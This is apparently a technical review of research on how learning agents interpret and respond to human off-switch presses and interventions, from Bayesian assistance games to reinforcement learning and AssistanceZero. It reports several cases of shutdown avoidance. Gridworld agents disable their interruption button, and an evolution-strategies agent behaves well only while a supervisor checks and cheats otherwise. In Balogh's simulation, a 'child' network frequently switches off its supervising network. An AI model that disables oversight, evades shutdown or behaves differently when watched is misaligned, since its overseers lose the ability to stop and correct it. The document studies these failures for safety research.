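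A robot can learn from the off switch even when the human gives a different kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues simulated a human who could either switch a robot off or correct its path near some lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so she switched the robot off. If the robot considered that she could have corrected its path instead, it became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, she corrected the path and left the switch alone, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered to her. These inferences helped when she had weighed one kind of feedback against the other, but a robot that assumed she had done so did worse when she had picked at random.

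How much an agent can learn from silence also depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose the owner looks up only half the time. Her chance of objecting falls to 0.45 for a bad job and 0.1 for a good one. The ratio is unchanged, so a command still lowers the value of digging to −9.8. But after silence digging is worth only about 3.8, and if she has gone out for the day it stays at 1. An agent that overestimates how closely people watch it will therefore interpret a command correctly but treat silence as stronger evidence of approval than it is.

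This mistake gets worse over several steps. If the robot treats each silent step as new evidence, three of them raise its confidence from 70% to 99.9%. But if she had gone indoors, all three silences had the same cause, and none of them was evidence about the bush.

The agent can also be wrong about what the human was able to do. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In their simulations, most such errors made little difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases it came to believe the opposite of the truth. They tested demonstrations rather than off switches, but the same thing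 could happen with a switch. If the owner couldn't reach the button and the agent assumes she could, it will take her not pressing it as approval of something she wanted to stop.

How much an agent can learn from a user's silence varies a great deal from person to person. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each worked through 20 web tasks, such as searching for flights, with an AI agent they could take over from at any time. One group hardly ever intervened, and its data contained no interventions for a model to learn from. If a user lets everything pass, her silence is almost no evidence of whether she is happy with the agent's work.

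Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that interruption habits also change with experience. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, even though they more often let it run without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that new users have less need to interrupt because they check each step beforehand. An agent that used the same likelihood for every user would misjudge both groups.

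### When do people actually step in?

The Boltzmann formula assumes that people press the off switch when stopping is better than continuing. Robotics researchers have tried to learn from data what actually makes people intervene. The human in these studies usually takes over the controls instead of switching the robot off, but the robot similarly has to explain why she stepped in.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from the example of a household robot whose hand is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. You would probably step in if the jar were glass, but you might not bother if it were plastic. You would also have to decide before seeing what the robot does, based on what you expect it to do. Their model makes an intervention likelier when the human's own action would be much better than the one she expects from the robot:

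P(intervene | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − c)

Q(s, a) is the value of the action a that she would take in situation s, and Q̄(s) is the average value of what she expects the robot to do. The cost c represents the effort of intervening, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The cost corrects the Boltzmann formula's unrealistic prediction that people press the button half the time when stopping and continuing are equally good.

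MILE trains two neural networks together, one to predict what the human would do and one to predict what she expects the robot to do. It learns from the steps where she leaves the robot alone as well as from those where she intervenes. On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole, it reached 80% success after four rounds of training, with three attempts per round, while competing methods improved little. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the arm. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network classifier, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. It also did well in simulation, but the simulated humans followed MILE's own rule, so the tests with real people are more convincing.

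MILE considers only the current situation, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation because people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that this limitation matters. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a highly successful policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every situation and action. Just before people took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but it had stopped making progress.

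They turned this into a simple rule that an intervention is likely if the value of the situation has risen by less than some threshold over the last few steps. They compared this rule on new data with one triggered by single bad actions, and with random guesses at the rate people actually intervened.

| Model of the trigger | Share of predicted interventions that happened | Share of real interventions predicted |
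|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted never happened, so most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment is still unexplained. The study's protocol may also have favored this predictor. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress, and if they had been instructed to do so, this pattern would be expected.

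Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Guo and colleagues found that people often took over from web agents that had got stuck or were repeating themselves. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and another 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

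People who intervene also do not always choose a better action. In the robot arm study, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, by the researchers' value estimates. This makes MILE's assumption that people step in when they have a much better action doubtful, at least for these tasks. Researchers who simulate interventions with the wrong trigger can also misjudge which algorithms work best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their performance with real people, and simulated humans who intervened when progress stalled produced exactly the same ranking. The ranking changed when the simulated humans reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random.

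An agent that is wrong about what triggers a shutdown will learn the wrong thing from being stopped. Suppose the rose bush owner objects only when the work drags on, but the robot still assumes she would stop a bad job with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.2. If it gets stuck on a root and she calls it off, it will conclude that she probably treasures the bush. It stops, as she wanted, but it may refuse to work on her roses next year.

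The opposite case is more dangerous. If the digging goes quickly and she says nothing, the robot mistakes her silence for approval and becomes 95% sure that she wants the bush gone, although she was silent only because of the pace. If she then realises which bush it is and shouts, the robot's confidence falls only to about 81%. Because of the earlier mistake, digging still looks worth about 4, and the robot carries on instead of obeying her.

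Even if the robot knows the right trigger, its θ must also cover more than whether she wants the bush. When she calls the robot off for being slow, it has a reason to stop only if θ can represent that she is tired of waiting or would rather finish the job herself.

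## What do standard reinforcement learning agents learn about being shut down?

A standard reinforcement learning agent has no uncertainty about its objective, so it can't conclude from a press that its owner is tired of waiting or that she treasures the rose bush. It learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number it receives after each step, and its designers choose the rule that produces it, so the agent has no θ to infer. It treats people as part of the environment, like doors and weather.

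The agent usually maximises its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95, a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

### Shutdown as the end of future reward

Agents in the Dreamer family learn a world model from experience and then practise inside it. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which proposes a variant, lists the parts of DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short code, and another network keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions. The model uses the code and the memory to predict the reward and a continuation flag, which is 1 if the episode (one attempt at the task) goes on and 0 if it ends. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that during practice the model predicts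 each new code from the last one, so it needs no new observations from the real environment.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for scoring these imagined episodes. Without a step that blends short and long forecasts, the calculation is:

V_t = r_t + γ · c_t · V_{t+1}

V_t is the return from step t onwards, r_t is the predicted reward, and c_t is the predicted probability that the episode continues. If c_t is 0, V_t includes no later reward.

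Suppose a robot can work in the hall or in the shed, with a reward of 1 per step in either place. In the hall, the owner switches it off with probability 0.1 at each step, and in the shed nobody can reach it. With a discount factor of 0.95, its return is 20 in the shed and 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9, in the hall. Practice inside this model will teach the robot to work in the shed. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the returns are −20 and −6.9, and the robot will learn to work in the hall, where the owner is likely to switch it off. Neither result depends on her reasons for switching it off.

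The model may still become very good at predicting presses without treating them as evidence about whether the robot should carry on. If the owner frowns before she reaches for the switch, a frown will lower c_t, but it won't lower the predicted reward for carrying on unless the designers' rule takes her mood into account. The training data may also contain no examples of what she prevented. If she stops the robot just before it drills through a water pipe, the recording ends before the flood.

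The engineers who label the data decide whether a shutdown counts as the end of an episode. If they record it as a pause, the continuation flag stays at 1 and the agent loses only time when someone presses the button.

### What a value-trained model can leave out

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a world model that predicts only the reward, the value (the expected return from a situation) and the policy (which action to choose). It does not reconstruct what the agent observes. The survey *World Models* notes that these predictions were enough for superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

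Training changes such a model only to make those three predictions more accurate. Suppose one owner stops the robot gardener when it is about to damage something she treasures, and another stops it when her phone rings. If both stop it equally often and it loses the same reward each time, the model can use one internal state for both owners without making any error that training would correct. Dreamer's model is also trained to predict observations, so it may keep track of the phone, but that extra detail doesn't change the reward for digging.

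If the reward rule ignores the owner's tastes, a value-trained model could keep the link between a press and θ only by accident. Training would favor keeping the link if her tastes affected the reward, for example if she scored every job by how much she liked the result.

### Agents that learn nothing from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) set out to build agents that learn nothing from a press of the shutdown button. They assume that the operator has already given the agent the correct reward function, so a press gives the agent no information about its objective and can only distort what it learns about the task.

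Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it indoors, which earns it 0. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot has a reason to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce another bias.

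"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's actions instead of changing its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows an "interruption policy", such as standing still, as if it had chosen to. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

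Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of the next situation s′:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the best action a′ available in the next situation, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows.

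Suppose walking straight through a corridor is worth 10 to a robot, but half the time an operator overrides it and makes it stand still, which is worth 2. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, and Sarsa values it at 6. If a detour is worth 8, the Q-learning robot will keep entering the corridor and the Sarsa robot will take the detour.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent still tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow this, they let a button press take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a simple change makes it so.

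### The gridworld off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues turned this problem into a test for neural network agents. The agent moves around a small map of a warehouse, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. On the way it must cross a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, which makes its path longer but gives the highest expected reward. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they also scored it on a hidden measure that counts only the uninterrupted episodes.

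The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each, with 20 random starting points, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruption.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the code recorded during an interruption. When the robot tries to go left and the interruption pushes it up into a wall instead, Rainbow has to record the action as "up". If it recorded "left", it would learn that going left from that tile often fails. It would then treat the interruption as part of the environment, and pressing the button would be worthwhile. The same choice should matter for a Dreamer agent, because its world model learns what follows each recorded action.

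### Which learning rules avoid interruption?

Leike and colleagues suspected that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, adapt to interruptions, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning ignore them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy doesn't determine which algorithms adapt.

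A modified-action Markov decision process extends the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the rewards. It adds a rule P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, the agent's chosen action always happens. With an off switch, the rule sometimes replaces that action with "stand still". Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

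An agent can avoid interference by moving to situations where there is less of it, for example by disabling the off switch or hiding from the supervisor. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt worked out which learning rules encourage each strategy.

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that get the most total reward. That total already reflects any reward lost to interruptions, so the best policy is the one that gets the most reward despite them, and both kinds of avoidance can help. Q-learning's equation for the best policy doesn't contain P_A, so its solution is the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

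Whether Sarsa accounts for interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its updates. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action its policy would have chosen, and it converges to the same policy as Q-learning even though it learns on-policy. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that actually happened, including any interruption. It therefore accounts for future interruptions but chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out. This gives it a reason to seek situations with less interruption, but no reason to make its policy look acceptable. In some problems empirical Sarsa has no stable solution, but it converges if one exists.

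They tested these predictions on a task with a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3. The averages below follow from these rules.

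| Algorithm | Job it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves | Cheats | 2.7 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. An agent that always did the job properly and chose reality would score 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking, which Langlois and Everitt describe as a kind of "treacherous turn". They argue that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents may be the most desirable, despite their very low scores, because they cheat openly and so reveal the flaw in the reward.

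Langlois and Everitt also ran slightly modified versions of two of the gridworlds. In the off-switch test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tended to leave the switch alone, although individual virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other test, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its later moves are then random, which makes the goal hard to reach. The two algorithms that left the switch alone drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

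These learning rules treat the operator's interruptions and the whisky's effects alike, because both replace the agent's chosen actions with others, so an algorithm accounts for the replacement in both cases or in neither. The designer can separate the cases manually by choosing which replacements to record as part of the environment. An agent that treated a button press as evidence of what its owner wants could separate them itself, because the whisky's effects don't depend on what the owner wants.

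An agent can also avoid shutdown without reasoning about it while running. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different consequences. If someone disconnected the gridworld button after training, an agent that had learned to step on it would keep doing so, because the training process, rather than the trained agent, adapts to the consequences of interruption.

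### A network that can switch off its supervisor

An agent may also leave its supervisor in charge because doing so earns more reward. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, calculates how much more reward is needed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. Balogh argues that a machine would first have to learn to care, and so gives the learning network the role of the child.

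In a small simulated world, a "mother" network supervises a "child" network. The child network earns a reward of r_o for each step it spends on its own task. People sometimes get thirsty, and the child network can bring them water for a token of thanks worth R. If it proposes to leave someone thirsty past the deadline, the mother network ends its run, and it earns no more reward.

Balogh then gives the child network an action that switches the mother off. This takes one step, after which it can work on its own task forever without interruption, for a return of γr_o/(1 − γ). Keeping the mother is equally good when:

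R / r_o = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

Here p is the chance of a new request for water at each step. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8165, so the child network does better to switch the mother off if the thanks are worth less than about 82% of a step of its own task.

The simulations used R = 3. At r_o = 6, the ratio was only 0.5, and R would have had to be about 4.9 to make keeping the mother worthwhile. The child network frequently switched her off in all five runs of each version in which she ended the child's run. In other versions, she corrected mistakes without ending the run, and the child network almost never switched her off. It had no need to remove her because she did the work for it, so it hadn't learned to help.

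The exact threshold is specific to this tiny world, and Balogh calculated the training updates directly from the world's rules rather than from trial and error. But the calculation shows how an agent can tolerate supervision without learning anything from it. If the reward for the agent's own task rises while the reward for accepting supervision stays the same, the agent will eventually earn more without its supervisor.

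### Do capable agents learn what people want anyway?

A more capable agent might seem bound to learn what its owner wants, simply because it has to understand its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove part of this. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n stages. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action in one situation leads to another, with an error of at most:

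√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

We can extract this model by offering the agent a choice between two goals and watching which one it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often an owner presses the switch when her robot starts the mower, and she always turns the robot back on afterwards. We ask the robot to bring about either "at most k presses in the next 100 starts" or "more than k presses". A competent robot will pursue the more likely one. If it changes from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, its policy contains the information that she presses the switch about 30% of the time.

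An agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 must encode the probability of a 30% event to within about 7 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, but the models extracted from them were still accurate on average. Richens and colleagues prove that no such model can be extracted from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

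The theorem covers how the environment changes, including through presses of the switch, so a general agent may have to know how often its owner presses it in each situation. But the agent can predict her presses accurately without connecting them to what she wants. In the theorem, the agent is told its goal, so it has no unknown goal to connect them to. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the whole situation, whereas θ is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random, but it is still about a model of the environment.

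Even the theorem's guarantee about forecasting presses has gaps. With the same n and δ, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 1% is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could ignore a rare shutdown altogether and still satisfy the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which a permanent shutdown would make impossible.

An agent might still learn something very like θ to predict presses better. For example, if the owner stops every job that threatens her roses, an agent that learns this will predict her behaviour more accurately. But unless its reward depends on her wishes, it can use that knowledge to do those jobs while she is out. An agent that both infers and pursues θ needs a different design.

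An agent can ignore, avoid or permit a shutdown without inferring anything about its objective, so watching whether it leaves the switch alone doesn't show how it models a press. Balogh proves more generally that if harm to other people affects neither a network's reward nor anything else it learns from, training will produce the same policy whatever counts as harm. When Balogh reversed every harm label in the simulated world, a child network trained only on its own reward learned exactly the same behaviour.

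## Can a learned planner connect human actions to human goals?

An agent that infers θ still has to use that inference when it plans. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a system to do both in their Minecraft building game, which has more than 10^400 possible house plans. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, which determine the position after each move and the final score. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on what the human does, and the score depends on the human's goal, θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

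### Four outputs from one history

AssistanceZero uses a neural network that takes the history h as input, meaning everything both players have done so far. The network outputs a policy and a value, as MuZero's does, and also a probability distribution over θ and a probability for each action the human might take next.

In Minecraft, the θ output gives each cell in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid a probability for each of ten block types. It treats the cells separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "if this wall is three blocks high, so is that one". The network can link the walls only when the history changes. After the human breaks a block off the top of one wall, the network can use the longer history to revise its estimate for every wall.

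The connection between a press and θ would have to work the same way. The network's human-action output averages over everything the human might want, so it doesn't give the probability of a press under each θ. A press counts as evidence about θ only if adding it to the history changes the network's θ output.

### How the search uses a predicted action

AssistanceZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many imagined continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation repeats four steps:

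1. Choose an assistant action that has a high estimated value, or that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
2. Sample a human action from the human-action output.
3. Work out the new situation and add both actions to the history, which becomes h′.
4. Estimate θ again from h′, and use the new estimate to calculate the reward.

When the simulation reaches a history it hasn't visited before, the value output estimates the rest, and the search passes the total back to the earlier steps. The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. The reward in step 4 is:

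R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p(θ | h′)

Here s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and the sum runs over every θ. Because h′ contains the human action from step 2, an imagined action changes the imagined belief.

Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that a certain cell should hold glass, and the simulated human puts glass there. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so at that estimate her move is worth −0.8. But she knows what belongs there, and if seeing her place the glass raises the estimate to 95%, the move is worth 0.9. A search that kept the old estimate would score many of her best moves as errors and favour plans in which she did less.

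Laidlaw and colleagues also give a less noisy version of the formula for games where the reward splits into a human part and an assistant part. It uses the new estimate, p(θ | h′), for the human part and the old one, p(θ | h), for the assistant part. The assistant chose its action without knowing θ, so only the human's action reveals anything about θ.

### What waiting is worth inside the search

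The robot gardener could plan its work on the rose bush with the same kind of search. As before, digging is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the owner stops every bad job and no good ones, and the θ output has learned this, her approval makes the robot certain that the job is good.

| | θ re-estimated after her decision | Old estimate kept |
|---|---|---|
| Value of digging once she approves | 10 | 1 |
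| Value of waiting | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Value of digging at once | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | Wait | Bypass her |

These figures are the same as those for the two robots that illustrated the covariance condition, but here a single planner produces both results, depending only on which history it uses to estimate θ.

The less noisy formula can give the wrong value when there is an off switch, because it assumes that the assistant's part of the reward doesn't depend on what the human does at the same moment, and pressing the switch cancels the assistant's action. An engineer who multiplied the old value of digging by the chance of approval would get 0.7. The original formula avoids this mistake because it scores the whole outcome with the updated belief.

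### A consistency condition that training doesn't enforce

Let b(θ) be the current belief, q(a) the predicted probability that the human takes action a, and b_a(θ) the belief after a joins the history. If all three come from a single probability distribution, then for every θ:

Σ q(a) · b_a(θ) = b(θ)

The sum runs over her possible actions. The agent's updated beliefs, averaged over what she might do, must equal its current belief. It can expect to learn something from her, but it can't expect to end up more confident that she treasures the bush, because then it should already be more confident. The robot that waits meets this condition because its belief that she treasures the bush would be 0 after approval and 1 after a press, and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is its current belief.

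Nothing in AssistanceZero's training enforces the condition, because none of the five terms in its loss function compares the current belief with the average of the updated ones. This is an inference from the published loss function, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report a test of it. One term trains the θ output to give a high probability to the true house plan, and another trains the human-action output to give a high probability to what the human did. Two more train the policy and the value. The fifth keeps the θ output close to its earlier predictions so that it doesn't overfit to recent houses.

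With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the condition would hold anyway, because the true probabilities score best on both outputs. The condition is most likely to fail after actions the network has rarely seen, which usually include shutdown presses.

Suppose a robot has learned to respond to presses but not to approval. After a press, it is certain that she treasures the bush. After approval, it still believes there is a 30% chance that she does. Its average belief after her response is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51, although its current belief is 0.3. This robot would obey a press, because it would then expect digging to be worth −20. But it values waiting at only 0.7, so it digs before she can press anything. A test that only checked whether it obeyed commands would miss this problem.

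Meeting the condition isn't enough for deference either. A robot that treats every press as random keeps its belief at 0.3 whatever she does, so its average belief is also 0.3.

Statisticians call a closely related requirement the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) states it for predictions about future data and tests language models against it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025), that work found substantial deviations in modern transformer-based models. Networks trained on simulated data may do better. *Position* (2025), which argues for training such networks to make Bayesian predictions, found small violations in the first few steps and none after that. AssistanceZero's θ output is also trained on simulated episodes, so it may be nearly consistent on ordinary building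 moves.

Researchers could measure whether a model updates its beliefs correctly. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether the direction of a model's belief change is predictable from its prior belief, which it shouldn't be. Researchers could also train models to update correctly. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) adds a loss that penalises the gap between a network's belief and the correct update under its own learned model.

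### How well AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns which actions earn reward without planning ahead. They tested both with the same simulated human, on houses that neither had seen in training. Working alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. The best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and reduced the human's actions to 191. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced them to 158.

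They think PPO fails because it has to learn both to predict the goal and to act on the prediction from one noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. Giving PPO an extra output to predict the house plan didn't help, and the assistant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8% between otherwise identical versions. A network can estimate θ without using the estimate well when it acts.

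The best PPO assistant earned reward only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks instead. With a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work that the human would have done equally well.

AssistanceZero performed just as well without search after training, when the policy output chose every action. The search had already shaped the policy, so a trained assistant could wait for a human without working out what her decision would reveal.

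An assistant also needs a good model of human behaviour to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight such models. Two learned to maximise reward, using PPO and AlphaZero. Three copied the recorded actions, and three used piKL, which combines copying with tree search. The table shows both reward-based models and the best model from each of the other two groups. Prediction error is the cross-entropy measured on people building alone, and lower is better.

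| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copying | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann choice, which is also the assumption behind the standard formula for the likelihood of a press. Here it was by far the worst at predicting people. Laidlaw and colleagues also paired the assistants with models other than the ones they were trained with. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. People building a house don't behave much like noisy maximisers, and there is little reason to expect them to behave more like noisy maximisers when they press an off switch.

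Sixteen people then tried the assistant trained with piKL. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its behaviours resemble deference. It watches the human outline a foundation before digging it out, and participants were impressed that it removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two. The evidence that it learns from corrections comes from participants' comments and example episodes, with no count of how often this happened.

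The game has no off switch. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so the assistant never has to choose between finishing a job and letting someone stop it. The penalty for a wrong block is one point, and anyone can remove the block, whereas a destroyed rose bush can't be restored. Training also supplied θ as a label, since the program had the plan of every house, but nobody has a comparable record of what people wanted each time they stopped a machine.

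### Learning about goals without labels

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to infer people's goals without labels. A model watches someone act and proposes several possible goals, each with a probability. It earns more reward when the goals are plausible to begin with and when they make the observed actions likely, as estimated by a separate planner or language model. It also gets a bonus for spreading probability over several goals, which discourages it from settling on one too early.

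If the model can list all the plausible goals, it maximises this reward by outputting the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The training therefore ties the belief about θ to a model of human behaviour, which AssistanceZero's separate losses don't do. The belief will still be wrong if the planner misjudges how people act.

In a simulated household, an assistant using a small model trained this way sped up a simulated person by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% for the same model without the training. Without the bonus for spreading probability, the gain fell to 5.2%. With 12 real people, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the untrained one. The assistants fetched and carried objects, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether they would stop when asked.

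REVOIR, another language-based assistant, plans explicitly around what people might say (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). It lists possible meanings of a request, simulates how a user who meant each one would answer a question, and updates its belief after each simulated answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort for the user. If we ignore that effort, Good's result about free information applies. The paper proves this from the consistency condition, assuming the assistant picks the best available action after hearing the answer. Asking has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

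REVOIR can also learn from corrections after it acts. On ambiguous questions with simulated users, one version asked up to 5.6 clarifying questions when its answer ended the conversation. When users could correct the answer, it needed two to four clarifying questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good. It had learned that answering first and accepting a correction often took fewer exchanges than asking.

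The same reasoning would be dangerous for the rose bush. In REVOIR's model, a wrong answer earns nothing but never does harm. To save computation, REVOIR also assumes that the chance of a correction doesn't depend on what the user wants or what the answer says. The calculation therefore uses what the user says in a correction as evidence about θ, but not the fact that the user objected.

### When a single action has to be enough

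A robot can treat a person's action as evidence and still leave her no way to change what it believes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with their two Tetris shapes. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

Suppose the robot assumes that she chooses at random among the moves that suit her shape, without considering how the robot will react. If she wants A, she must place her block at the side. If she wants B, she does so half the time. After a side block, the robot's belief in A rises from b to at most:

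2b / (1 + b)

If the robot starts with a 20% belief in A and she places her block on the side, its belief rises to only 33%, so it still builds B by placing its own block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot concludes that she wants B and completes it. She has no move that leads to A whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

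Their solution is a robot that expects her to choose her move partly for what the robot will infer from it. If she wants B, placing a block on top is the safer signal, because the robot might take a side block to mean she wants A. The robot can therefore conclude from a side block that she wants A. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain which shape she wants after one move, however unlikely that shape seemed before.

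They prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible play in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce her reward. They tested it by calculating the robot's beliefs in the two-shape game for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. The tests had no human participants, no learned network and no shutdown command. "Corrigible" here means she can steer the robot to either goal with her next move.

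The solution can also make the robot less accurate if she isn't trying to signal which shape she wants. With a 20% chance that she wants A, the original robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, because it always builds B. If she chooses at random among the moves that suit her, the new robot always gets A right but gets B right only half the time, so it builds the right shape 60% of the time overall. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot like theirs still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do. For a shutdown command, that responsiveness may justify some unnecessary stops.

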